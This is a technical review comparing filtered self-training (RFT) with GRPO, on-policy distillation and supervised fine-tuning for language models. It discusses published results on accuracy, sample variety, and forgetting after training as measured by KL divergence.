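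| Qwen3, third stage | RL checkpoint, for answers with reasoning | Rejection sampling | RL checkpoint | Curated answers without reasoning |
| GLM-4.5, unified model | Three kinds of expert model after RL | Format, correctness, reward models and tool-use checks | Base model | None described |
| GLM-4.5, agent training | RL checkpoint | Not specified | Not specified; probably weights from before RL | None; new answers replace the cold-start data |
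| DeepSeek-R1, third stage | RL checkpoint, for reasoning | Correct and readable answers | Pretrained base model | About 200,000 samples for other tasks |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | RL checkpoint | Reward threshold, judge model and agreement between answers | Pretraining checkpoint | Short-answer data |

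## The case for using reinforcement learning or distillation instead

Whether a team restarts from the reference model or continues from a checkpoint, filtered self-training ends with SFT on a stored set of answers. Some developers think this step is the weak point. A filter with a pass rate of 0.3 discards 70% of the sampled answers, along with any information about how they went wrong. From the first update, the answers it keeps become less representative of what the model would now produce, but an RFT run may train on them for several more epochs.

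Both problems are less severe with RL. It uses failed answers to steer the model away from mistakes, and it samples new answers every few updates or after each one. A team that already has an RL checkpoint could skip filtered SFT and run more RL, with new prompts for the abilities it wants to add. If another model already has those abilities, the team could use on-policy distillation, in which the checkpoint generates the answers and the other model scores every token.

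### What failed answers add

GRPO calculates each answer's relative score, or advantage, from the rewards r of all K answers to the prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers to a prompt are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. GRPO makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas RFT trains on the two correct answers and ignores the other six. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt with either method.

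Failed answers matter less than this suggests, because subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right] = \nabla p - b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y|x) = \nabla p$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. With unlimited fresh samples, training on successes alone would therefore move the model in the same direction as training on both successes and failures.

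Real batches are small, which makes updates noisy, and including the failures in training can reduce that noise. In the two-answer example, if the right answer, A, has a probability of 0.5 and training uses only the successes, a batch with six As moves the model three times as far as a batch with two. If training first subtracts 0.5 from every reward, each A raises A's score by 0.25. Each B now has a negative reward, which raises A's score by the same amount, so every batch gives the same update. But the benefit depends on the pass rate, and at 0.9 the subtraction makes the updates in this example noisier.

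Training on failures can also help preserve variety over many updates. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A₁ and A₂, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer, B, with probability 0.5. If A₁ is the only sampled answer that passes the filter, and training raises its score until its probability reaches 0.6, A₂ falls to 0.11 and B to 0.29. If training instead lowers B's score until its probability falls to 0.29, the pass rate is the same, but A₁ and A₂ rise to 0.43 and 0.29, keeping their original ratio.

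*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) supports this by citing experiments in which Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones separately. Rewarding correct answers alone raised accuracy with one attempt but lowered pass@k (the share of problems solved within k attempts) at larger k. Penalizing wrong answers alone often matched GRPO.

In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) used failures without running RL. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs one step at a time, guided by a tree search, and ran two rounds of expert iteration. The training data included formalized textbooks and the model's own successful proofs. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer steps that led to a finished proof over alternatives that the search had tried from the same position.

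Some of the rejected steps were mathematically valid but did not lead to a proof. For example, to prove that a sum of terms u log(u/v) − u + v is at least zero, the model might split off the v terms. Lean accepts the step, but the remaining expression may be negative, so the proof can no longer succeed. Fine-tuning only on finished proofs never trains the model against such steps.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
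|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.25% | 32.00% |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 28.75% | 50.00% |
| Then standard DPO | 31.00% | 52.00% |
| Then DPO that also penalizes valid but unhelpful steps | 36.25% | 53.50% |
| The same, with less weight on improbable tokens | 37.75% | 55.25% |

Some of the improvement could come from the additional training rather than from the failures. But more expert iteration would probably not have done as well, because Li and colleagues found that the first round brought the largest gain and each later round added less. They attribute this to the difficulty of the remaining problems. The model rarely solves these problems, so filtering leaves little data on them.

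### GRPO against RFT on the same prompts

Chaudhry ran the most direct comparison of the two methods, on a synthetic counting task. In one problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the median (652). Each problem has a single integer answer, so a verifier can check it exactly.

All runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Chaudhry compared three sets of training prompts: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed prompts that the base model had answered correctly one to seven times in eight attempts. Chaudhry ran each combination of method and prompt set with three random seeds.

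For RFT, the base model generated 192 answers to each prompt before training, and the filter kept every distinct correct one. Each GRPO run lasted 300 steps and generated eight new answers to each of eight prompts per step, for a total of 19,200. RFT started with the same number of answers before filtering on the easy and mixed sets, but only 14,016 on the curated set. Chaudhry tried nine RFT configurations on each prompt set and kept the best, but used a single untuned recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT could not explain a lead for GRPO.

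There was also a three-round version of expert iteration, which continued from the latest weights and sampled 64 answers per prompt in each round.

| Training | Accuracy, most probable tokens | Average accuracy of sampled answers | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, easy prompts | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| RFT, mixed prompts | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
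| RFT, curated prompts | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Three-round RFT, curated prompts | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

GRPO led RFT by 10.9 points on the curated prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 15.1. GRPO used more samples on the curated set, but that cannot explain its lead there, because it also led by 8.4 points on the easy set and 9.2 on the mixed set. Single-round RFT barely changed accuracy when the model always chose the most probable token. It did improve accuracy on sampled answers, but GRPO with a reward for correct formatting alone raised that accuracy further, to 60.3%. RFT may therefore have taught the model mostly to finish its answers properly.

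Most of GRPO's improvement on the mixed and curated sets came from hard test problems. The base model solved 29.0% of these, the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and GRPO with mixed prompts 58.0%. In RFT's mixed training set, only 595 of the 7,961 surviving answers (7%) came from hard prompts, although 34 of the 100 prompts were hard. This imbalance arises when developers keep every correct answer. Limiting the number of answers per prompt might have helped, but Chaudhry did not test this.

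GRPO also filters prompts, because a group of answers with identical rewards has no effect on the weights. Chaudhry predicted that giving RFT the curated prompts would recover most of GRPO's lead. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the mixed ones, a difference small enough to be noise. Curation may have removed useful data. It cut 20 hard prompts, at least 15 of which could have contributed training examples, because the larger sample of 192 answers contained a correct one for all but five of the 100 mixed prompts.

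Sampling three times instead of once recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The remaining 7.7 could come from failed answers, comparisons within each group, sampling 300 times instead of three, a learning rate five times as high, or the larger number of samples. The experiment cannot separate these causes. Even the 3.2 points are uncertain, because evaluating the same model on a different computer changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

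Answer length also complicates the results. Any answer that reached 4,352 tokens scored zero, and the models trained with GRPO wrote longer answers than those trained with RFT. On the main test, GRPO would still lead by 7.8 points on the curated set even if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong. On a harder test with larger ranges and more steps, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that test.

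Training on the curated prompts took 5.9 GPU-hours with RFT and 25.1 with GRPO, not counting the initial sampling that all the RFT runs shared. But finding good RFT settings took another 18.5 GPU-hours, so with evaluation included, the totals were 26.3 for RFT and 29.4 for GRPO. A team that already knows which settings work would save much more GPU time by using RFT. On the easy prompts, RFT took longer to train than GRPO (21.3 hours against 15.5) because it made eight passes over nearly 14,000 answers.

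The results come from one task and one small model, and every run started from a pretrained base model. They show that GRPO can beat a simple version of RFT by a wide margin, but not how the two compare when training starts from an RL checkpoint.

### How often the model samples new answers

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. According to Chaudhry, they report that RAFT, which trains only on successful answers, is competitive with both GRPO and PPO. Their RAFT sampled from the current policy at every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems, whereas Chaudhry's single-round RFT sampled only from the base model and reused the answers to at most 100 problems for several epochs.

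Both results can hold if training on fresh samples matters more than training on failures. RAFT also discards failures, so if discarding them hurt performance a lot, both experiments should have shown it. Fresh sampling also makes the methods much more alike, because a loop that samples again after each update and keeps every success follows the plain policy gradient.

But three rounds of sampling closed only about 30% of the gap in Chaudhry's experiment. More frequent sampling might have closed the rest, or the shortage of prompts might have made failures more valuable. To find out, researchers would have to vary how often the model samples while keeping the prompts, the number of answers and the learning rate fixed.

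In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared expert iteration with PPO and a third RL method on mathematics problems. All three performed about equally well, though expert iteration was ahead in most cases and needed about as many samples as PPO. The researchers concluded that none of the methods explored far beyond the solutions that the supervised models could already produce. These experiments predate the current long-reasoning models, so they are weak evidence about RL today.

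*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with small models pretrained for the study. One 150-million-parameter model reached 60% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, after PPO. When trained with three rounds of expert iteration instead, it stayed below 45%, even though each round sampled 64 answers per problem from the newest model.

The two methods also differed in their starting weights. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the original base model in every round of expert iteration, while PPO kept updating the same weights. They suggest that these restarts explain why expert iteration changed the model's behaviour so little. If so, continuing from the latest checkpoint might have closed some of the 15-point gap, but they did not test this. The experiment therefore gives as much reason to avoid restarting with a small dataset as to prefer PPO.

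### RL alone, or after a filtered round

A team can also run RFT first and then RL. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that write and run code to answer questions about weather data, such as what the lowest surface temperature in Antarctica is. A verifier gave each answer full or partial credit. For RFT, they kept at most two fully correct runs per question, which stopped easy questions from dominating the training data.

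| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 64.8% |
| RFT | 49.8% | 67.5% |
| RL | 57.2% | 68.7% |
| RFT, then RL | 52.1% | 70.8% |

RL beat RFT at both model sizes while using fewer samples. Each RL run used about 2,800 samples (44 steps of 64), while RFT used about 5,700 per model, judging by its figures. RFT still achieved well over half of RL's improvement.

It is unclear whether running RFT before RL helps. The 27B model did best with this sequence, but the 4B model did worse with it than with RL alone. RFT may have made it harder for RL to improve the smaller model, perhaps by making its attempts less varied, but Yu and colleagues did not test this. They trained each version once and used the same 125 questions to choose the best checkpoints and to report these scores. The five-point difference for the 4B model is some evidence of a real effect, but the two-point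 difference for the 27B model could easily be chance.

### When good demonstrations exist

Unlike RL, training on outside data doesn't require the model to already succeed at some of the tasks. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) shows how large this advantage can be. Sagtani and Garg had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct diagnose simulated faults in AI training jobs from configuration files and logs, and a program gave partial credit for each part of the answer. They trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 perfect answers from the program that had generated the tasks, with GRPO, or with fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

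| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with unfamiliar wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

On the unfamiliar tasks, demonstrations accounted for 51.5 of the 51.8 points that the full sequence gained. The main comparison on these tasks excluded the simplest ones, and in it GRPO added 0.33 points (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.68). On the hard tasks, GRPO's effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

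After SFT, the model's remaining errors were mostly consistent. On more than half of the tasks it had not fully solved, three sampled answers all received the same score. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group, so Sagtani and Garg think these repeated errors left it little to learn from. Further rounds of RFT would have much the same problem, because a filter cannot select a better answer when every sample makes the same mistake.

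The setup strongly favoured the demonstrations, which were free of errors and came from the same generator as the test data. The RL stage ran for only 60 steps, with one random seed. The demonstrations did not come from the model, so the experiment did not test whether filtered self-training would have matched them. It does support buying or writing demonstrations before running a long RL stage, at least for narrow tasks where correct answers are easy to obtain.

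Some methods, such as SRFT (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), avoid choosing an order by training on demonstrations and RL samples in a single stage. CHORD, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, minimizes (1 − μ) times the GRPO loss plus μ times the SFT loss. Setting μ to 1 and later to 0 would give the usual sequence of SFT and then RL. One version of CHORD gradually lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05. Another keeps μ fixed but multiplies each demonstration token's loss by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that token. This weight is largest at p = 0.5, so tokens with a very high or very low probability have little effect on training. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1, the token-weighted version scored 18.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 17.1% for the best sequence of SFT and RL and 13.2% for GRPO alone.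 The demonstrations came from another model, so CHORD has not been shown to help when the supervised examples are the checkpoint's own filtered samples.

### Reliability and variety

A model can become more accurate on a single attempt without being able to solve more problems. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO with curated prompts raised the average accuracy of sampled answers from 42.5% to 76.3%, but the base model already solved 98 of 100 problems within 64 attempts. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally. It did not expand the range of solved problems, though the test left little room to show an expansion because only two problems remained. RFT did not expand the range either.

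Zhao and colleagues could observe the narrowing directly because their pretraining data contained solutions in three distinct formats. A 150-million-parameter model used all three before PPO, but within the first epoch it came to write almost entirely in one, short Python programs. Single-attempt accuracy rose, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model kept some of the other formats, its 64-attempt result held steady, and its single-attempt accuracy was about the same.

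PPO usually settled on the most accurate format. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of one dataset in pretraining, PPO converged on that dataset's format even though the model was more accurate in another, and overall accuracy fell. Expert iteration shifted the formats much less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could help preserve variety, which would favour restarting from the base model.

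Narrowing does little harm if users see only one answer and that answer is usually right. It matters more if the team plans another round of training, because the RL checkpoint will generate the answers available to the filter or the next RL stage. *ProofOptimizer*'s RL stage improved single attempts but worsened the best of 32 on harder problems, so a later filter would have had worse answers to choose from on those problems. A team that replaces filtered SFT with more RL therefore needs to monitor pass@k as well as single-attempt accuracy.

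### On-policy distillation

Ordinary distillation is SFT on answers from a stronger model, the teacher. The model in training, the student, learns what to do after each part of a good answer, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation has the student write the answers instead:

1. The student samples an answer to a prompt with its current weights.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token the student wrote.
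3. Each token receives a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The student samples again.

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the score is +0.47. If the teacher would have given it 0.1, the score is −1.6. Summed over an answer and averaged over the student's samples, these scores equal the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, with the sign reversed:

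$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_S(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

On-policy distillation addresses both objections to filtered SFT, because the samples stay fresh and failed answers are still useful. The teacher can give low scores to the tokens where an answer went wrong. A 1,000-token answer gets 1,000 scores from the teacher instead of a single reward from a verifier. Grading takes little compute because the teacher doesn't have to generate any text.

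However, the teacher's scores measure agreement with the teacher rather than correctness. They don't penalize the student for mistakes the teacher would also have made, and a student that matches the teacher perfectly has nothing more to learn from it. The scores may also be unreliable when the student writes something unlike the teacher's training data. Distillation also requires a good teacher, which is usually trained with RL, so it can't replace RL for every model.

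Alibaba compared RL with on-policy distillation while training the smaller Qwen3 models. Starting from the same 8B checkpoint, RL raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% and used 17,920 GPU-hours. Distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. RL left the share of problems solved within 64 attempts at 90.0%, while distillation raised it to 93.3%. That gain is only one problem on a 30-problem test, but it fits the idea that distillation can give the student approaches it would rarely find by itself.

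Several developers have since adopted the method for large models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training specialist teachers for different areas, some with RL, and then distilling them into one student using the student's own samples. Zhipu combined GLM-4.5's experts by fine-tuning the base model on their filtered answers. For GLM-5 (2026), Zhipu added a final stage of on-policy distillation, with checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers.

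An RL checkpoint can also teach the model it was trained from. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then used the resulting checkpoint to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in seven to ten times fewer gradient steps than the RL had taken. This method restarts training from the reference model without a fixed set of filtered answers, since the student generates every answer and the checkpoint only grades them. The team still has to choose the prompts, so a skill that no prompt requires may not carry over.

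## What keeps earlier abilities intact: the filter, fresh samples or the starting weights

Fine-tuning an RL checkpoint on another model's solutions can remove most of what RL taught it. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *SRFT* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, with GRPO on 46,000 problems and then fine-tuning the checkpoint on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

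| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.0 |
| SFT only | 47.3 |
| RL only | 49.4 |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4 |
| RL, then SFT with a KL penalty | 38.3 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5 |

SFT after RL removed 12.0 of the 15.4 points the model had gained. On AIME 2024 the score fell from 21.2 to 10.5, below the base model's 14.1. All five benchmarks test mathematics, so the model lost a skill that the new round was meant to teach. The experiment does not show how much the model forgot on other tasks.

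Wrong solutions are an unlikely cause. The dataset was filtered with Math-Verify, a program that checks mathematical answers, to remove solutions with unverifiable answers. A few errors may remain, because the larger collection it came from guarantees only that each problem has at least one correct solution. But training on the same solutions raised the base model's score by 13.3 points, so they were good enough to learn from.

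Fu and colleagues' experiment was a poor test of whether a KL penalty can protect an RL checkpoint, because they penalised divergence from the base model, which pulls the policy back towards its behaviour before RL. It is also unclear which weights the run started from. Another table in *SRFT* reports, for SFT with a KL penalty, scores almost identical to this run's on all five benchmarks, and it does not indicate that RL came first.

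Fu and colleagues believe that RL had reduced the model's plasticity. They tracked its entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. Entropy was low after RL, rose sharply when SFT began, and levelled off after about 90 steps. When SFT started from the base model, entropy rose only briefly, then kept falling as scores improved.

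After SFT, the base model scored 47.3 and the RL checkpoint scored 37.4, which is evidence for restarting from the base model when the answers come from another model. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because *SRFT* elsewhere reports 54.3 for SFT alone and 23.5 for the base model.

### Is some loss unavoidable?

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that developers cannot treat SFT and RL as independent stages. The two have different objectives, and progress on one can undo progress on the other.

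The argument that RL raises the SFT loss depends on the assumption of "SFT optimality", meaning that SFT has already minimized the loss, so any later change in the policy can only raise it or leave it the same. Similarly, later SFT cannot improve the reward of an RL checkpoint that has reached the maximum possible reward, though it could still improve a checkpoint that stopped short of that maximum.

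This reasoning predicts the direction of the change but not its size, which varies widely. Fu and colleagues' model lost 12 points on average, while Qwen3-32B lost at most 1.9 points on any benchmark when Alibaba fine-tuned its RL checkpoint on data that included the checkpoint's own filtered answers. The two models also differ in many other ways, so finding out whether those answers limited the loss would require experiments that change one thing at a time.

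### Filtering for correct answers

Chen and colleagues ran such experiments on instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), answering exam questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They measured the average change in accuracy on the other two tasks, along with a mathematics test and two safety tests.

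Ordinary SFT used answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, filtered to keep only the correct ones. Each table cell gives the change on the trained task, followed after the slash by the average change on the other tasks, both in percentage points.

| Model | Training | Countdown | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT on correct outside answers | +25.5 / −36.4 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.2 / −27.8 |
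| Llama 3.1 8B | REINFORCE | +7.5 / +0.8 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +17.8 / −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | +60.4 / +0.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT on correct outside answers | +10.4 / −29.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +24.2 / −5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | REINFORCE | +11.9 / +0.1 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GRPO | +29.2 / +0.3 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +17.0 / −0.2 |

Llama lost 38.5 points on other tasks after SFT on MMLU, even though every answer in the SFT data had passed a correctness check. GRPO improved its MMLU score by more without lowering its scores on other tasks. A correctness filter checks whether an answer solves the training problem, but not what else will change when the model learns to write that answer.

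Chen and colleagues also tested one round of ordinary RFT. They sampled five answers to each prompt from the initial model and fine-tuned it on all the correct ones for two epochs. They give exact losses on other tasks for the two smallest models. In the table, positive numbers are points lost, and numbers in brackets are the KL divergence of the initial model from the trained one.

| Model | Trained task | Outside answers | Own answers, sampled once | GRPO |
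|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 26.2 (61.1) | 6.9 (52.4) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 28.9 (48.4) | 34.6 (39.3) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 24.2 (1,254.7) | 25.3 (796.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 6.2 (47.8) | 3.0 (25.0) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 11.9 (9.2) | 14.0 (3.0) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 29.5 (846.6) | 19.5 (896.1) | 0.9 (34.9) |

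Across the six cases, the models lost an average of 17.2 points when trained on their own answers, 21.2 when trained on outside answers and 0.6 when trained with GRPO. In three of the six cases, training on a model's own answers caused a larger loss than training on the larger model's answers. Sampling once from the model being trained and filtering for correctness is therefore not enough to keep earlier abilities intact. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, classifies stored SFT answers as off-policy even when an earlier version of the model wrote them.

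Learning rate accounts for part of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the trained task, even after ten epochs instead of two. Joshi and colleagues attribute much of the reported forgetting to poorly chosen learning rates and batch sizes, so they would expect a better setting to close more of the gap.

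### Sampling again at each epoch

Chen and colleagues then changed only how often the model generated new training data. Their iterative version of SFT sampled and filtered answers again at the start of every epoch. On the trained task, it matched or beat SFT on outside answers, and it showed mild or no forgetting compared with GRPO.

In the first epoch, this procedure is the same as training on answers sampled once, because the initial model generates the answers in both cases. The benefit must come from later epochs, when one model reuses the old answers and the other trains on new ones from its updated policy. Chen and colleagues tested it only on the two Qwen models, trained on IFEval and MMLU. They did not test it on Llama, which forgot more, or on Countdown, where Qwen forgot most.

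*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives further evidence that fresh sampling is what protects earlier abilities. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods, which let them vary where the answers came from separately from whether training used wrong answers.

| Method | Source of answers | Uses wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Low |
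| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Current model | No | Low, similar to GRPO |
| SFT | Outside data | No | High |
| SimPO, a preference-training method | Outside data | Yes | High, similar to SFT |

REINFORCE with these rewards is the same as RFT that samples new answers before every update. It discards wrong answers but retained earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. This comparison suggests that a model does not need wrong answers to avoid forgetting, though they can improve what it learns.

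Chen and colleagues ruled out two other features of RL as the main reason it forgets little. GRPO forgot about as little without a KL penalty as with one, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. REINFORCE also forgot little, even though it doesn't compare answers to the same prompt as GRPO does, but it learned less. On Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO.

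Perfectly fresh data may not be necessary either. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers saved during a GRPO run, the model gained slightly less than with GRPO and forgot only slightly more. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. In both cases, RL had already found accurate answers close to what the initial model would write, and SFT could copy them.

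### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues explain their results using the two directions of the KL divergence. Let π* be the policy with the best balance between reward and closeness to the initial policy π₀. It gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. SFT on samples from π* minimises the forward divergence, while RL minimises the reverse:

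$$\text{SFT: } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi) \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Chen and colleagues observed that RL caused less forgetting than SFT, although the KL divergences that the two methods minimise suggest the opposite. SFT minimises forward KL, which should make the model cover every kind of answer that π* often produces. RL minimises reverse KL, which a model can keep fairly low by concentrating on one kind of good answer and ignoring the rest.

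They looked for an explanation in a simulation that replaced language with points on a line. The target distribution had two peaks, an old one for earlier knowledge and a new one for the new task. When the model could form only one peak, forward KL preserved more of the overlap with the old peak, in line with the usual reasoning. Gaining 0.9 of the overlap with the new peak meant losing 0.64 of the overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL.

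The result reversed when the model started with two humps, one near the old target and one some distance from the new target. Under forward KL, the training samples came from a region to which the model assigned almost no probability. Training first stretched the new hump to reach them and then moved probability out of the old hump, losing 0.12 of the overlap there. A lower learning rate avoided this loss, but the model then failed to reach the new target. Under reverse KL, the samples came from the model itself, so training moved the new hump towards its target and left the old one largely in place.

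A language model has many more kinds of behaviour than the simulation's two-humped curve, so the simulation gives only an intuition for how forgetting might work. It also shows a limit to RL's protection, because reverse KL began to cause forgetting too as Chen and colleagues moved the new target farther away.

SFT behaves like forward KL in these experiments because its samples come from a fixed source, not because of its loss function. For a single prompt, SFT on fresh correct answers follows the same direction as the policy gradient, so an SFT loss can produce RL's updates if the model keeps generating the data.

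### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that forgetting depends on how far the model π has moved from its starting policy π₀ on the new task. They measure this distance as D_KL(π₀‖π), averaged over prompts from that task. If the claim is right, a team could estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

The best-known figure in support of the claim is an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. It comes from a small image classifier. In the researchers' language-model experiments, the R² was 0.71. They first trained the classifier to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured forgetting on the clothing images. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many policies were equally accurate.

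Chen and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting in language models. Its square, 0.27, is comparable to the R² of 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues report for language models. However, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve, which can follow the data more closely than the straight line that a Pearson correlation assumes.

The correlation of 0.52 pools three tasks whose KL values are on very different scales. Llama 3.2 1B forgot nothing when trained on Countdown with GRPO, at a divergence of 70.6, but lost 26.2 points when trained on IFEval with outside answers, at a lower divergence of 61.1. Countdown's largest values, above 800, dominate the calculation. Taking the logarithm of the 18 published values raises the correlation to about 0.62, so differences of scale explain only part of the disagreement.

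KL divergence also fails to predict which of some methods causes more forgetting within a single task. When trained on MMLU, both small models diverged less with their own answers than with outside answers, but forgot more. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting in every case. A large difference in KL seems to be a useful warning sign, but a smaller value doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

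In the image experiment, other measures did worse than forward KL divergence, which gave an R² of 0.96. Reverse KL divergence was close at 0.93, but measures of how much the weights had changed gave only 0.34 to 0.58. Two checkpoints can thus be far apart in their weights and still behave alike, so weight distance is a poor basis for deciding whether to continue or restart.

### Why the closest correct answers can still cause forgetting

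According to *RL's Razor*, training on the filtered answers in RFT should pose very little risk to earlier abilities, because no other distribution over accepted answers is closer to the policy that generated them. Shenfeld and colleagues build on this to prove that policy-gradient RL converges to the accurate policy closest to its starting point. The proof assumes that the available policies form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which is not generally true of neural networks.

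The image experiment had only ten possible labels, so the researchers could calculate the accurate distribution closest to the original model's and train on it directly with SFT. The resulting model forgot less than the one trained with RL.

Chen and colleagues' models forgot a great deal when trained on their own filtered answers. A likely reason is that a few stored answers represent the model's whole distribution poorly. If a model gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. If the dataset has five such answers to a prompt and the model learns to reproduce them exactly, each will have a probability of 0.2, about 7,500 times as high. The KL divergence of the memorised distribution from the original is then 8.9, even if every answer the model could have written was correct and the filter changed nothing.

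Sampling new answers at each epoch reduces this problem because the model has less time to memorise any one set. More answers per prompt, fewer epochs or a lower learning rate should also help. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but they did not vary the number of stored answers, so they did not test it.

Rejection sampling minimises the divergence of the new policy from the old, but *RL's Razor* measures forgetting by the divergence of the old policy from the new. Suppose the old policy is right half the time. As training raises the chance of a right answer to 0.99 and then to 0.999, the first divergence levels off at 0.69. The second rises from 1.6 to 2.8 and has no upper limit, because the new policy almost never writes the wrong answers that the old one often wrote. Rejection sampling can therefore keep the first divergence as small as possible while the second keeps growing.

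### An unfamiliar style of reasoning

The distance between two sets of answers doesn't show how they differ. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a change in how the model reasons can damage earlier abilities more than unfamiliar content does. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to general chat prompts, then tested them on unrelated tasks.

Scores on instruction-following and multiple-choice questions mostly did not fall, but some models got much worse at mathematics, especially at problems that need long reasoning. Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a weak teacher can't fully explain the decline.

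The researchers tentatively blame reasoning style, meaning the phrases, formatting, order of steps and checks that a model normally uses to work through a problem. Qwen models usually set out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas. After training on chat answers from Llama 3.1 8B, they stopped doing this and had to reason in a form their earlier training had not prepared them for.

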